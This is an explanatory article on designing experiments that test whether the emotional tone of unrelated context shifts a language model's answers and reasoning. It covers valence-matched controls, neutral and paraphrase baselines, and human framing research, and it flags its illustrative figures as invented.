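# Designing experiments that test how positive and negative context changes a language model's reasoning

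## Valence, context and what it means to match them

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generates an answer from all the text it receives, much of which may be irrelevant to the question. For example, a user might ask for business advice in the same conversation where they have just described a miserable day, or an assistant program might read a cheerful newsletter before drafting a budget. Researchers who study positive and negative context want to know whether the emotional tone of that unrelated text changes the answer, and whether it changes the reasoning behind it. In the human version of the experiment, which is decades old, people read something pleasant or unpleasant and then judge an unrelated matter.

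An invented study, with invented numbers, illustrates the terms. A model reads a 150-word account of a school concert. In the positive version, the new sound system works, the hall is full and the parents stay to applaud. In the negative version, the sound system fails, the hall is half empty and the parents leave early. The model then advises a small bakery on whether to replace its accounting software, and a scorer rates the advice from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly for).

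The concert account is the *context*. Engineers often use that word for everything a model receives, including the question, but in these experiments it means the text before the question. *Valence* is how positive or negative a text is. *Arousal* is how intense or agitating it is, whether positive or negative. A resigned account of a poor concert and an account of parents screaming at the headteacher are both negative, but the second is much higher in arousal. A writer who tries to write a happy passage and a sad one can easily end up with a jubilant one and a listless one. These differ in both valence and arousal, so the writer cannot tell which difference changed the model's answer.

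The bakery question is the *target question*, and its wording is the same in every condition. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text is the *reasoning trace*. The advice might score 60 after both concerts even though the trace is mostly about saved hours in one case and lost invoices in the other, so a researcher who looks only at scores can miss a change in the reasoning.

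The design depends on the concert being unrelated to the bakery. In *Beyond valence*, Lerner and Keltner (2000) distinguish integral affect from incidental affect. Integral affect consists of feelings that are relevant to the judgement at hand, such as the regret a gambler expects to feel about a bet. Incidental affect consists of feelings that ought to be irrelevant to it, such as a good mood caused by sunny weather. If the passage described another bakery's disastrous software change, its negative tone would come with relevant evidence, and a more cautious answer would be good advice.

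### Priming, framing and anchoring

The concert study is an example of *priming*, in which earlier material affects a later task. Its closest precedent in humans is a 1983 study by Johnson and Tversky, which Lerner and Keltner describe. Participants read newspaper stories written to put them in a good or bad mood, then estimated how many people die each year from various causes. Those who had read the unpleasant stories gave higher estimates.

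*Framing* changes the description of the choice itself. A researcher could tell the model that nine in ten bakeries that switched software kept the new program, or that one in ten gave it up. Only the wording differs, provided the two versions carry the same information, and ensuring that they do takes some care.

In *anchoring*, an earlier number pulls a later estimate towards it. For example, a best guess at the yearly cost of software tends to be higher after a question about whether it will cost more or less than $9,000 than after the same question with $900.

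People confuse the three partly because one passage can combine several of them. Suppose the good concert raises $9,000 for the school and the bad one raises $200. A later question about the bakery's budget then follows both an anchor and a change of tone, and no analysis of the scores can separate their effects. A framing effect can also arise if the researcher rewords the bakery question to suit the mood of each passage, which is one reason to keep the wording of the target question identical.

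### Two meanings of "valence-matched"

Researchers use "valence-matched" for two different comparisons, and a reader of a methods section often has to work out which one the writer meant.

The term *valence-matched* has two uses. In one, the two passages differ only in valence. For example, a passage about a good concert and one about a bad concert have the same length, topic and style, and mention the same sound system, hall and parents. *Opposed pair* is a clearer name for these, because valence is the one thing that does not match. In the other use, a *valence-matched control* is as negative (or as positive) as the passage under test but describes something else.

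| | Opposed pair | Valence-matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | Concert goes well; concert goes badly | Concert fails because the sound system breaks; concert fails because of heavy rain |
| Same in both | Length, topic, style | How negative the text is |
| Different | Valence | Content |
| Question | Does tone matter? | Is it tone or content that matters? |

Suppose the advice averages 62 after the good concert and 54 after the bad one (invented figures). Gloomy text could be making the model more cautious, but the difference could also come from the new sound system that breaks in the bad version. A model that has just processed a story about failing technology might advise against new software even if the story were told without gloom. Careful matching cannot rule this out, because the sound system's failure is part of what makes the bad version bad.

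The rained-off concert helps separate the effect of tone from that of the broken equipment. If the advice after it also averages 54, the equipment was probably incidental and tone remains a good explanation. If it averages 61, most of the eight-point difference came from the equipment (these figures are also invented). Both comparisons are needed, because the positive passage shows what happens after positive context and the second negative passage helps identify which part of the first made the difference.

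### Fear and anger

The best-known evidence that content can matter at equal valence comes from research on fear and anger. Both are unpleasant and high in arousal, so measuring only those two properties would not distinguish them. Lerner and Keltner argued that the two emotions involve different assumptions about the world. An angry person feels sure of what happened, blames somebody else for it and thinks that people can control events. A frightened person feels uncertain and thinks that circumstances control events. Lerner and Keltner used the term "appraisal tendency" for the way people carry these assumptions over to the next thing they judge. Anger should therefore make the world look less risky and fear should make it look riskier, whereas a theory based on valence alone predicts pessimism from both.

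Lerner and Keltner tested this on 97 undergraduates. The students filled in questionnaires on how prone they were to fear and to anger, then estimated annual American deaths from 12 causes, including strokes and floods. With both traits in one regression, the more fearful students gave higher estimates and the angrier ones gave lower estimates. This is thin evidence on its own, partly because the anger result only just cleared the usual threshold for statistical significance (t = −2.00). The study also measured the students' existing temperaments and didn't induce either emotion, so something else in their lives could explain the difference. Lerner and Keltner themselves called for studies that manipulate the emotions.

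*Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) reported that fear and anger had opposite effects on risk estimates and risky choices, whether the emotions were part of people's natural dispositions or induced by the experimenters. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people, so sorting passages only into "positive" and "negative" can group together emotions with opposite effects. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* extended the pattern to a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans after the attacks of September 11th. Fear raised their estimates of risk and anger lowered them, for both natural and induced emotions.

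Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three of the 2001 paper's four experiments with 780 American participants and found more mixed results. Fear again went with pessimism about future life events overall. Anger again went with optimism, but only when Lu and colleagues held fear and happiness constant; on its own, it went with slightly less optimism (a correlation of −0.15). For unpleasant events such as illness or theft, angry and fearful people were both more pessimistic, as expected under a valence theory. In choices between a safe and a risky option, angry people were more likely to choose the risky one, but fearful people were not reliably less likely to do so.

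Lu and colleagues also added hope, which is positive like happiness but uncertain like fear. Hopeful people were more optimistic than fearful ones when judging ambiguous events, although the two groups should have been similar if certainty and control were what mattered. The replication left out the fourth experiment, which induced emotions, so the causal evidence still comes from the earlier work. It seems that two emotions of the same valence can push a judgement in opposite directions, and that whether they do depends a good deal on the judgement.

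Suppose the concert study used two accounts of bad concerts. In one, smoke fills the hall and nobody knows where it is coming from. In the other, the organiser has double-booked the hall and blames the children. Raters find the two accounts equally negative and equally intense, but the bakery advice averages 46 after the smoke and 62 after the double booking (invented figures). A researcher who pooled the results would report 54 for "negative context", eight points below the good concert, and would miss the 16-point difference between the two negative passages.

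Something like this happens in at least one language model. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model that writes a reasoning trace, a series of choices between a sure sum and a gamble. With no emotion in the prompt, its choices closely followed the arithmetic, and it gambled when the average payout was higher than the sure sum. It almost never gambled when told to pretend to feel fear. Pretending to feel anger made it gamble more often, even when the average payout was lower than the sure sum. Both effects go in the same direction as in the human findings, though the fear effect is far more extreme than any seen in people.

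Tak and colleagues call their method "in-context priming", a name that could lead readers to confuse an instruction to act frightened with a story about a smoky hall. The instruction is much more direct, and a model that follows it is doing what the user asked. The concert passages contain no such instruction, so their effect could be far smaller, or absent.

### The same model, the same question, two contexts

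The causal question can now be put exactly. Take one model and one target question. Collect answers after the good concert, collect answers after the bad concert, and subtract:

effect = average score (model, question, good concert) − average score (model, question, bad concert)

This quantity is the *direction effect* for a single question and a single pair of passages. Everything on the right-hand side except the concert must stay the same, including the model version and settings, the instructions and the wording of the question.

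Psychologists can rarely make this comparison directly, because reading the sad story and advising the bakery can affect how a person answers the second time. Experimenters therefore randomly assign different people to the two stories and rely on the groups being alike on average. The same model can answer the same question under both conditions, because in a new conversation with any memory feature switched off, it has no record of the first story or the advice it gave.

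In a large-scale experiment, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*) put the same test questions to three models with and without a one-sentence emotional opening, keeping the settings fixed. They wrote separate openings for happiness, surprise, fear, sadness, disgust and anger instead of just positive and negative ones. Accuracy mostly changed very little, though it varied more on questions about social situations. However, the test questions had right answers, so tone had less room to affect the responses than it would with an open request for advice.

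Two hundred answers from one model to one prompt give a precise estimate of how that model responds to one passage and one question. They don't show whether another concert story would have the same effect, and the analysis has to treat them as dependent data. They are therefore not equivalent to answers from two hundred human participants, who differ in age, temperament and experience, and whose average can tell us something about people in general. If the researcher switches off random sampling, as Tak and colleagues did, the repeats may add almost nothing, because the model should give the same answer each time.

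A model's training data may also include descriptions of the experiment. Lu and colleagues asked human participants whether they already knew the classic framing problem in their survey, and excluded those who did from the analysis of that problem. No one can confidently screen a model this way. By March 2022 the 2001 paper on fear and anger had nearly 5,000 citations, so its conclusions very likely appear many times in the training data of a model trained on a large share of the internet. When such a model becomes cautious after a frightening text, it could be reproducing what psychologists wrote about frightened people. Tak and colleagues altered their vignettes to reduce this risk, but they found emotional effects less stable in those tasks than in simple structured choices, and thought the alterations had left more room for differing interpretations.

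It is also harder to conceal the link between the context and the task from a model. Lerner and Keltner told their students that several researchers had pooled unrelated questionnaires to fill the hour, and this cover story aroused little suspicion. Concealment matters because people tend to discount a feeling once they trace it to an irrelevant source such as the weather. The model gets the concert and the bakery in one prompt, and the concert passage is still in its context as it writes. It may treat the passage as a clue to what the user wants, and a sentence in the trace linking the concert to the bakery would be some evidence of that.

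A difference in bakery scores between two concerts is evidence about how the text affects a model's output, but none of these experiments can show that a model feels anything. When Tak and colleagues told a larger Qwen model to act afraid, its reasoning trace began with a statement that the user wanted it "to pretend to be a human experiencing fear", followed by reasoning about what a frightened person would choose. The answer changed because the model followed an instruction. When they instead altered the model's internal activity directly, the trace contained phrases like "I'm shaking", but a system trained on human writing can produce such phrases whether or not it feels afraid.

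## Choosing which contexts to compare

Comparing the good and bad concert passages shows how much the bakery advice differs between them, but not what it would have been without either passage. Finding that out takes at least two more conditions. In one, the model sees only the bakery question. In the other, it first reads a *neutral passage*, which has the same length, topic and style as the other two but no good or bad outcome. For example, the school uses its usual sound system, about as many parents come as last year, and they go home at the end. Suppose the four conditions give the averages below, which are a new set of invented numbers.

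| Condition | Before the bakery question | Average score (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | Nothing | 50 |
| Neutral | An ordinary concert | 46 |
| Positive | A concert that goes well | 49 |
| Negative | A concert that goes badly | 39 |

### Three contrasts

Three subtractions pull these averages apart:

direction effect = positive − negative = 49 − 39 = 10

common shift = (positive + negative) / 2 − neutral = 44 − 46 = −2

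effect of any text = neutral − no passage = 46 − 50 = −4

The common shift is how far the positive and negative passages, on average, move the score from its value with a neutral passage. The effect of adding any text at all is the change in score when a neutral passage comes before the question, compared with the question alone.

Now imagine a study with only two conditions, the bad concert and no passage. It would find 39 − 50 = −11, and its authors could easily conclude that negativity makes the model 11 points more cautious. The three contrasts show where the 11 points come from:

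negative − no passage = effect of any text + common shift − half the direction effect = −4 − 2 − 5 = −11

Four of the points come from putting any concert story before the question, even a dull one. Another two also appear after the good concert, and only five depend on the concert going badly instead of well. A researcher who compared only the good concert with no passage would make the opposite mistake. The difference is −1, which looks like no effect, even though the model scores three points higher after the good concert than after the neutral one.

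The −11 is still the right number for some purposes, such as deciding whether a company should remove unrelated gloomy text from its prompts, but it doesn't measure the effect of negativity.

The common shift is the hardest of the three to interpret. Compared with the neutral passage, the good concert raises the score by 3 and the bad one lowers it by 7. Perhaps any eventful concert lowers the score by 2, and tone then moves it 5 points either way. Or perhaps bad news has a stronger effect than good news. Both descriptions fit the same three averages, so we can't distinguish them by analyzing those averages. The neutral passage might also have been slightly pleasant, which would make the bad concert's effect look larger than it is, so raters should score the neutral passage's valence too. The direction effect doesn't have this problem because it is calculated without the neutral passage.

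### Why "no passage" is not neutral

The four-point drop is invented, but real models do respond to irrelevant text. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long passage from Shakespeare's plays before olympiad-level mathematics problems. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, solved 74.5% of the problems without the Shakespeare and 67.8% with it. Its average reasoning trace shrank from about 28,800 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to about 16,400. In other set-ups, traces shrank by up to 74%. Accuracy didn't always fall. Gemini 3 Flash Preview reasoned for less time with the plays, but it scored 89.6% on a set of science questions with or without them.

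The concert story is far shorter than a play, but a few hundred tokens were enough to cut Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on another set of problems. When Rodionov and colleagues read the traces of a related model, they found only brief remarks that the extra text was irrelevant. A study that compared reasoning token counts with a gloomy passage and with no passage would therefore probably find shorter reasoning with the passage. Researchers could then attribute the difference to the passage's gloomy tone, even though text from Shakespeare also shortens reasoning.

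The length of a context seems to affect performance even when the added text has no content. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance still fell when blank space replaced the irrelevant words, though less in closed commercial models than in smaller open ones. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports that the damage from irrelevant openings levelled off at about 50 tokens, in tests of 1 to 300 tokens. Rodionov and colleagues found that reasoning kept getting shorter as they added more text. The effect of length thus depends on what is measured. Researchers can avoid this problem by making the neutral passage as long as the positive and negative ones, rather than comparing a one-sentence neutral opening with a 150-word description of a concert.

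Extra text can also push answers in one direction, which is especially easy to mistake for an effect of tone. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026), models answered questions about images, and adding irrelevant text usually lowered the share of "yes" answers. If the text had been sad, the drop would have looked like pessimism. Conversations have the same problem. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) addresses it by comparing distressed users with calm ones who state the same facts over the same number of turns.

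### Positive, negative and balanced histories

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a large experiment from earlier that year on models that judge many items in one conversation. The experiment used positive, negative and balanced contexts. Twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and open-source developers decided whether pieces of code were ready for use, whether online comments were acceptable and whether meals were healthy. They judged each of 63 items in a fresh conversation, and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgements. The earlier verdicts were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or an even mixture. The experimenter collected 84,088 answers.

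Earlier verdicts changed later ones. In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the most common answer differed from the one the model gave in a fresh conversation. Negative histories shifted answers about 1.5 times as much as positive ones. On the same items, the average shift, ignoring direction, was 0.169 after negative histories and 0.111 after positive ones. Increasing the number of earlier turns from 5 to 50 made almost no difference. The experiment didn't include histories shorter than five turns, so its results can't be used to tell how quickly the effect builds up. In a separate test of one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, answer probabilities did shift more after 50 turns than after 5.

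The direction of these shifts is much less certain than their size. The experimenter defined the score as the change in the probability of the answer that matched the history, which was "no" after a mostly negative history and "yes" after a mostly positive one. The scores averaged +0.053 after positive histories and −0.113 after negative ones, so by that definition negative histories made "no" less likely. Yet the write-up treats the minus sign as a shift towards "no" and concludes that models follow the history.

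The paper's examples support the definition over the conclusion. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, rejected five borderline comments every time in a fresh conversation and accepted them every time after a negative history. Each change has a score of −1. On the code questions, the same model's probability of answering "yes" started at about 0.13 and rose after both positive and negative histories.

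The direction effect depends on whether negative and positive histories shift answers in opposite directions or the same one. If negative histories lowered the share of "yes" answers by 11 points and positive ones raised it by 5, the direction effect is about 17 points. If both raised it, by 11 and 5 points, the direction effect is about −6, and most of the change is common to both kinds of history.

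Balanced histories had an average score of −0.101, nearly as large as that of negative ones. A balanced history has no majority answer to match, so the meaning of the sign depends on which answer the experimenter counted. The write-up describes the score as a general shift towards "no" whenever a model has made earlier judgements, but a shift towards "yes" seems likelier, at least for GPT-4.1 Nano. Its score on the code questions was −0.30, and a probability of "yes" that starts near 0.13 cannot fall by 0.30. In either direction, balanced histories moved the answers substantially, which is reason enough not to treat them as equivalent to no history.

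The choice of neutral text matters. In a follow-up with two of the models, the experimenter replaced 50 balanced judgements with 50 trivia questions and answers, such as the capital of France. On the code questions, GPT-4.1 Nano's score went from −0.30 to −0.05, and Llama 3.2 3B's from −0.45 to −0.18. Both fillers favoured neither answer, but only the judgements resembled the task. This is a reason for the concert study to use a neutral passage about a concert rather than, for example, the geography of France. Otherwise the common shift would include the effect of changing the subject.

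Researchers can easily avoid the confusion over signs by scoring the same thing in every condition. On the bakery scale, for example, a higher number always means stronger support for new software, whatever the model read first.

### Separating tone from content

A history full of "no" verdicts is negative in two ways, because the verdicts are unfavourable and the items being judged are usually bad. Yao and colleagues varied these separately. They gave models the rules of a refund or warranty scheme, a request that could reasonably go either way, and three past cases that closely resembled the request. In some conditions the facts of the past cases clearly favoured approval, and in others they clearly favoured refusal. They marked all three cases "approve", marked all three "deny", or left the decisions out.

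DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved 51.5% of the requests when it saw no past cases. With them, its approval rates were as follows.

| Decisions shown on the past cases | Facts favour approval | Facts favour refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All "approve" | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| All "deny" | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the decisions in the accompanying cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 39.1 percentage points on average. When no decisions were shown, changing the facts so that those cases deserved approval lowered the rate by about 24 points. For example, one holiday guest complained that the hot water ran out after ten minutes. The complaint looked minor next to cases of guests who had no water at all, and the model denied the request.

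A less careful researcher would probably have compared good cases marked "approve" with bad cases marked "deny", since those are the combinations that turn up in real records. The approval rates are 40.0% and 32.1%, a difference of only eight points. The researcher might have reported that past cases have a small effect, when in fact two large effects had mostly cancelled out.

Cases without decisions are not necessarily a neutral condition. One set lowered approval by 17 points compared with no cases, and the other raised it by 7. In all six Claude and GPT models that Yao and colleagues tested, cases with favourable facts and no decisions also led to fewer approvals than cases with unfavourable facts. The effect of the decisions varied more between models. Four of the seven followed them, but the researchers found no such effect in the largest Claude and GPT models.

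Past cases are relevant to a refund decision, while a concert is irrelevant to accounting software, so the past cases are likely to have much larger effects than the concert, if it has any. But the design problem is the same. A dreadful concert could make the model's predictions for the bakery more pessimistic, or make the bakery's problems seem mild by comparison, and these two effects could cancel out to an average near zero.

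A stronger version of the study pairs the valence-matched control, the rained-off concert, with a concert that goes well because the weather is fine, and compares the two direction effects. If good and bad equipment differ by 10 points and good and bad weather by 3 (invented figures), then about 7 of the 10 points depend on the equipment, and a claim about tone in general should be based only on the other 3. If both pairs differ by about 10 points, tone is a much better explanation, although both pairs still involve a school concert.

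### The paraphrase baseline

Two passages that differ in tone also differ in wording, however closely they are matched. "The parents stay to applaud" and "the parents leave early", for example, also differ in rhythm and sentence structure. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every edit to a prompt is therefore a *compound treatment*, which changes both the property being studied and the words that express it. There are countless ways to describe a bad concert, and a model may respond differently to each, so the effect of negativity has no single value until the researcher specifies which descriptions to include.

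There are several ways to handle this problem in causal inference. Researchers can define the edit so narrowly that its versions no longer differ in effect, or write many versions and check that the effect is stable. Yang and colleagues take a third approach, estimating an average effect and testing whether it exceeds the effect of harmless rewording.

One paper's opening example uses 919 medical questions in which the patient's gender should make no difference to the diagnosis. Swapping the gender words changed 14.9% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, while rewording a sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.272), so the 14.9% is not good evidence of gender bias. A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after rewording. This difference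 was statistically significant (p = 0.038), so the larger model is probably somewhat sensitive to gender, but much less than the 7.4% alone would suggest.

For the comparison to be fair, the paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit under test. Yang and colleagues counted the share of tokens that each edit changed and had GPT-5.2 write a paraphrase that changed the same share, to within half a percentage point if possible. In one case the gender swap altered a single token, so the paraphrase did too, turning a "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one. Heavier paraphrasing changes more answers. One model changed 6% of its answers about whether patients could look after themselves at home when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they altered 60%.

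#### Comparing an edit with its paraphrase

The simplest of their measures is the *flip rate*, the share of answers that change. It misses any change that leaves the preferred answer in place, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. Yang and colleagues therefore also compared the probabilities themselves. For an original prompt with answer probabilities P and an edited one with probabilities Q, one measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

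JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q) / 2 and KL(P‖M) = Σ P(k) log [P(k) / M(k)]

The sum runs over the possible answers k. JSD is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. They also used KL directly, as well as two measures of how well the answers agree across all the prompts. For JSD and KL, they calculated a difference for every case:

excess = distance(original, targeted edit) − distance(original, paraphrase)

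A paired t-test then tests whether the average excess is greater than zero. For measures with only one value per dataset, such as the flip rate, the difference was recalculated on repeated samples of cases drawn from the data.

With these tools they re-examined a study which had reported that changes of gender and writing style affected models more than they affected human experts. It used 100 medical cases and three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. Combining the three questions with four kinds of edit, five measures and two Llama models gave 120 tests. Only five were significant after a correction for the number of tests, and none of those involved gender. All five came from the smaller model and from the edit that added colourful language, such as exclamations and "really".

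Repeating the original prompt many times is not an adequate substitute for paraphrasing it. Yang and colleagues used both baselines to test 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, the edit made a larger difference than the model's normal variation between answers to the same prompt, but 12 of those 14 differences could not be distinguished from the effect of paraphrasing. The two tests used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain all of that drop, but a researcher who had only repeated the prompts would have reported many more effects.

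#### Small effects that survive

Yang and colleagues checked that an effect can still show up against a baseline this strict. When they swapped the gender words and asked the smaller Llama model whether the patient was male, 87% of the answers changed, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase.

In a subtler test, Qwen3-32B read 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and had to identify each person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse") by about 0.5. Gender swaps changed the final answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did, because the model was usually too confident for such a small shift to change its answer. The effect was still statistically unmistakable because its direction was so consistent.

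Another of their reanalyses used 70 scenarios in which a model recommends whether to approve something for a person of a given age, race and gender. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 in the larger Llama model, twice the size of the gender effect in the biographies. Yet none of the 14 demographic comparisons, including this one, differed detectably from the effect of paraphrasing. There were far fewer scenarios than biographies, and the tests measured the size of the change but not its direction. In a small study, failing to find a larger effect than paraphrasing is weak evidence that there is no effect.

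This distinction matters for the concert study because the direction effect has a sign. Harmless rewordings should raise some scores and lower others, so their average effect should shrink as the researcher adds more of them. If scores average 2 points higher with the good concert than with the bad one across many differently written pairs, tone may well have a real effect, even if a single rewording typically moves the score by 3 points (invented figures). The same 2-point difference from only one pair would be very little evidence of an effect.

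To build the baseline, the researcher rewrites the good concert so that it is just as good but worded differently, does the same for the bad one, and leaves the bakery question alone. JSD and KL are of little use here, because they need the model's answer probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide and which mean little for a page of open-ended advice. The scores can take their place:

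excess = |positive − negative| − |positive − reworded positive|

Each term should be an average over the same number of repeated answers, so that random variation inflates both differences equally. If rewording the good concert moves the average by 3 points, the 10-point gap between good and bad is clearly larger than the effect of wording. If rewording moves it by 9, the experiment mostly shows that the model is sensitive to wording. The same calculation should be done for the bad concert, in case one passage is unusually stable.

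Matching the amount of rewording will be harder here than in the gender experiments. A good and a bad concert may differ in a third of their words, and Yang and colleagues had trouble with edits of that size. Of 196 paraphrases that were supposed to change more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 came within half a point of the target, and the rest changed too little. Paraphrases that change too little make the baseline too low, so even their colourful-language result needs some caution. The baseline can also be too high. If a paraphrase accidentally makes the good concert slightly less good, it adds a real change of tone to the baseline, and a genuine effect may not exceed it.

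### Minimum conditions for each claim

Few studies need every condition. The table lists the smallest set of conditions that could support each claim. Every passage used in these conditions should come in several versions.

| Claim | Minimum conditions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Adding this gloomy text changes the answers | Negative; no passage | Negative − no passage |
| Unrelated text changes the answers whatever its tone | Neutral; no passage | Effect of any text |
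| Answers differ after good and bad passages, by more than wording explains | Positive; negative; paraphrases of both | Direction effect, against the paraphrase baseline |
| Tone causes the difference, not one particular detail | The above, plus valence-matched controls for both passages | Direction effect of each pair |
| Emotional passages of either kind move the answers | Positive; negative; neutral; paraphrases of all three | Common shift |
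| Bad news has a stronger effect than good news | As in the row above, with ratings showing that the two passages are equally far from neutral | (Neutral − negative) against (positive − neutral) |

A researcher who is interested only in tone and has a limited budget should drop the no-passage condition first, because measuring the direction effect doesn't require it. The paraphrases should be among the last things cut.

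## Keeping the information equal when the tone changes

A positive passage can give a model a good reason to answer more positively. For example, a story about another bakery's software change would be relevant evidence, even if its good and bad versions matched closely in length and style. The staff might save hours every week in the good version and lose a month of invoices in the bad one. The concert passages avoid this problem because they contain nothing about accounting software.

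Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how far the advice ought to move:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The odds are the chance that the bakery's change succeeds divided by the chance that it fails. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the passage if the change will succeed divided by its probability if the change will fail. Suppose an adviser starts at 60%, which is odds of 1.5, and thinks the success story is twice as probable if the change will succeed as if it will fail. The odds double to 3, or 75%. If the likelihood ratio for the failure story is one half, the odds fall to 0.75, or about 43%. These invented numbers produce a gap of 32 percentage points without any influence from tone. For passages about a school concert, the ratio should be very close to 1, so the adviser should stay at about 60% after either one.

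### Three kinds of framing

Psychologists have argued about this problem for decades in research on framing, which aims to change only the wording of a choice. In the classic example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. They told one group of 152 that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. They told another group of 155 that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

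On average, 200 people survive under every programme. Yet 72% of the first group chose the sure option, against 22% of the second.

Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain therefore feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600, while losing 400 for certain feels worse than a two-thirds chance of losing 600.

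Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, sorted such studies into three types, which the bakery can illustrate.

| Type | What the researcher rewords | Positive version | Negative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky-choice framing | The outcomes of a sure option and a gamble | A sure repair saves 200 of 600 invoices | A sure repair loses 400 of 600 invoices |
| Attribute framing | One feature of one thing | 90% of bakeries kept the program | 10% of bakeries gave it up |
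| Goal framing | The consequences of acting or not acting | Switch and you gain five hours a week | Don't switch and you forgo five hours a week |

A researcher who only labels texts "positive" and "negative" can mix these up and predict the wrong result. In the attribute example, the negative version should make the software look worse. In the goal example, both versions are arguments for switching, so the negative one could easily raise the bakery's score.

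The two versions in each pair in the table are meant to be logically equivalent, so if one is true, the other is too. Many studies use "framing" more loosely, for versions that stress different facts. For example, one account of the software might cover the hours saved and another the cost of training. Both could be accurate, but they give readers different information.

A researcher can stress different facts without withholding any by keeping the whole case in every prompt. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) did this with 100 medical case reports. Some questions drew attention to findings that suggested the correct diagnosis, and others to findings that suggested a wrong one. They also wrote versions that changed only the diagnosis or category named in the question, with no added premise, which helps to separate the effect of phrasing from the effect of directing the model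 to part of the evidence.

The same approach would not work well for the concert. If both accounts included the applause and the broken sound system, much of the difference in tone would disappear.

### What the choice of words reveals

Logically equivalent frames may not be equally informative. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue that listeners can learn something from a speaker's choice of wording. They call two frames *information equivalent* when listeners can't infer anything relevant to their decision from which frame the speaker used. They argue that a framing effect shows irrationality only when the frames are information equivalent.

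In a standard example, people rate ground beef more highly when it is described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe two explanations. The older one is that "lean" has nicer associations. The other is that shoppers who read "75% lean" infer that ground beef is usually less lean than that, and so reasonably rate it more highly.

The bakery's attribute frame has the same weakness. A consultant who mentions that one in ten bakeries gave up the program may well have expected fewer to do so. A language model could have learned to infer this, because it learns from text by people who choose their words for reasons. If it gives less favorable advice after "10% gave it up", it may be responding to what the wording suggests about the consultant's opinion rather than to the negativity of "gave up".

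Mandel objects that "200 people will be saved" does not rule out that some of the other 400 will survive too. In a 2014 experiment, described in *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015), he gave people a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region and then asked how they had understood the number in the sure option. Sixty-four percent had read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". Saving at least 200 people is better than letting at least 400 die, so someone who reads the numbers this way has good reason to take the sure option in one version and gamble in the other. The framing effect appeared only among people who had read the number as "at least".

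Mandel then spelled out both outcomes in each sure option. In one version, 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, and in the other, 400 would die and 200 would not. "At least" readings fell to 24%, "exactly" readings rose to 59%, and the frame no longer had a detectable effect on choices.

### How well the objections hold up

Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, replied by adding the word "exactly" to the disease problem, and reported that the effect persisted. In the largest test of complete descriptions, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) analysed the answers of 1,697 American adults, who each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual incomplete description of the sure option, participants chose the gamble 23.8% of the time in the gain version and 47.5%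 in the loss version. With both options described completely, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%, so the gap shrank from about 24 points to 10. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, had found the same pattern, though with only 97 people in that comparison.

DeKay suggests that earlier studies may have missed the remaining effect because they were small, usually with fewer than 100 people reading complete descriptions. However, about a quarter of Mandel's participants still chose "at least" after reading the complete version. Complete wording reduces the ambiguity but doesn't entirely remove it, so some of DeKay's 10 points could still come from differences in how people understood the options.

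His other conditions show how much people's choices depend on which facts each option includes. In terms of the 600-person problem, one gain version set "400 people are not saved" against "a 1/3 chance that 600 people are saved", and people gambled 62.0% of the time. One loss version set "200 people do not die" against "a 2/3 chance that 600 people die", and they gambled 20.7% of the time. The arithmetic is the same in both versions, but each shows the reader a different half of each option. Comparing them would reverse the famous effect, with people gambling 41 percentage points more often in the gain version.

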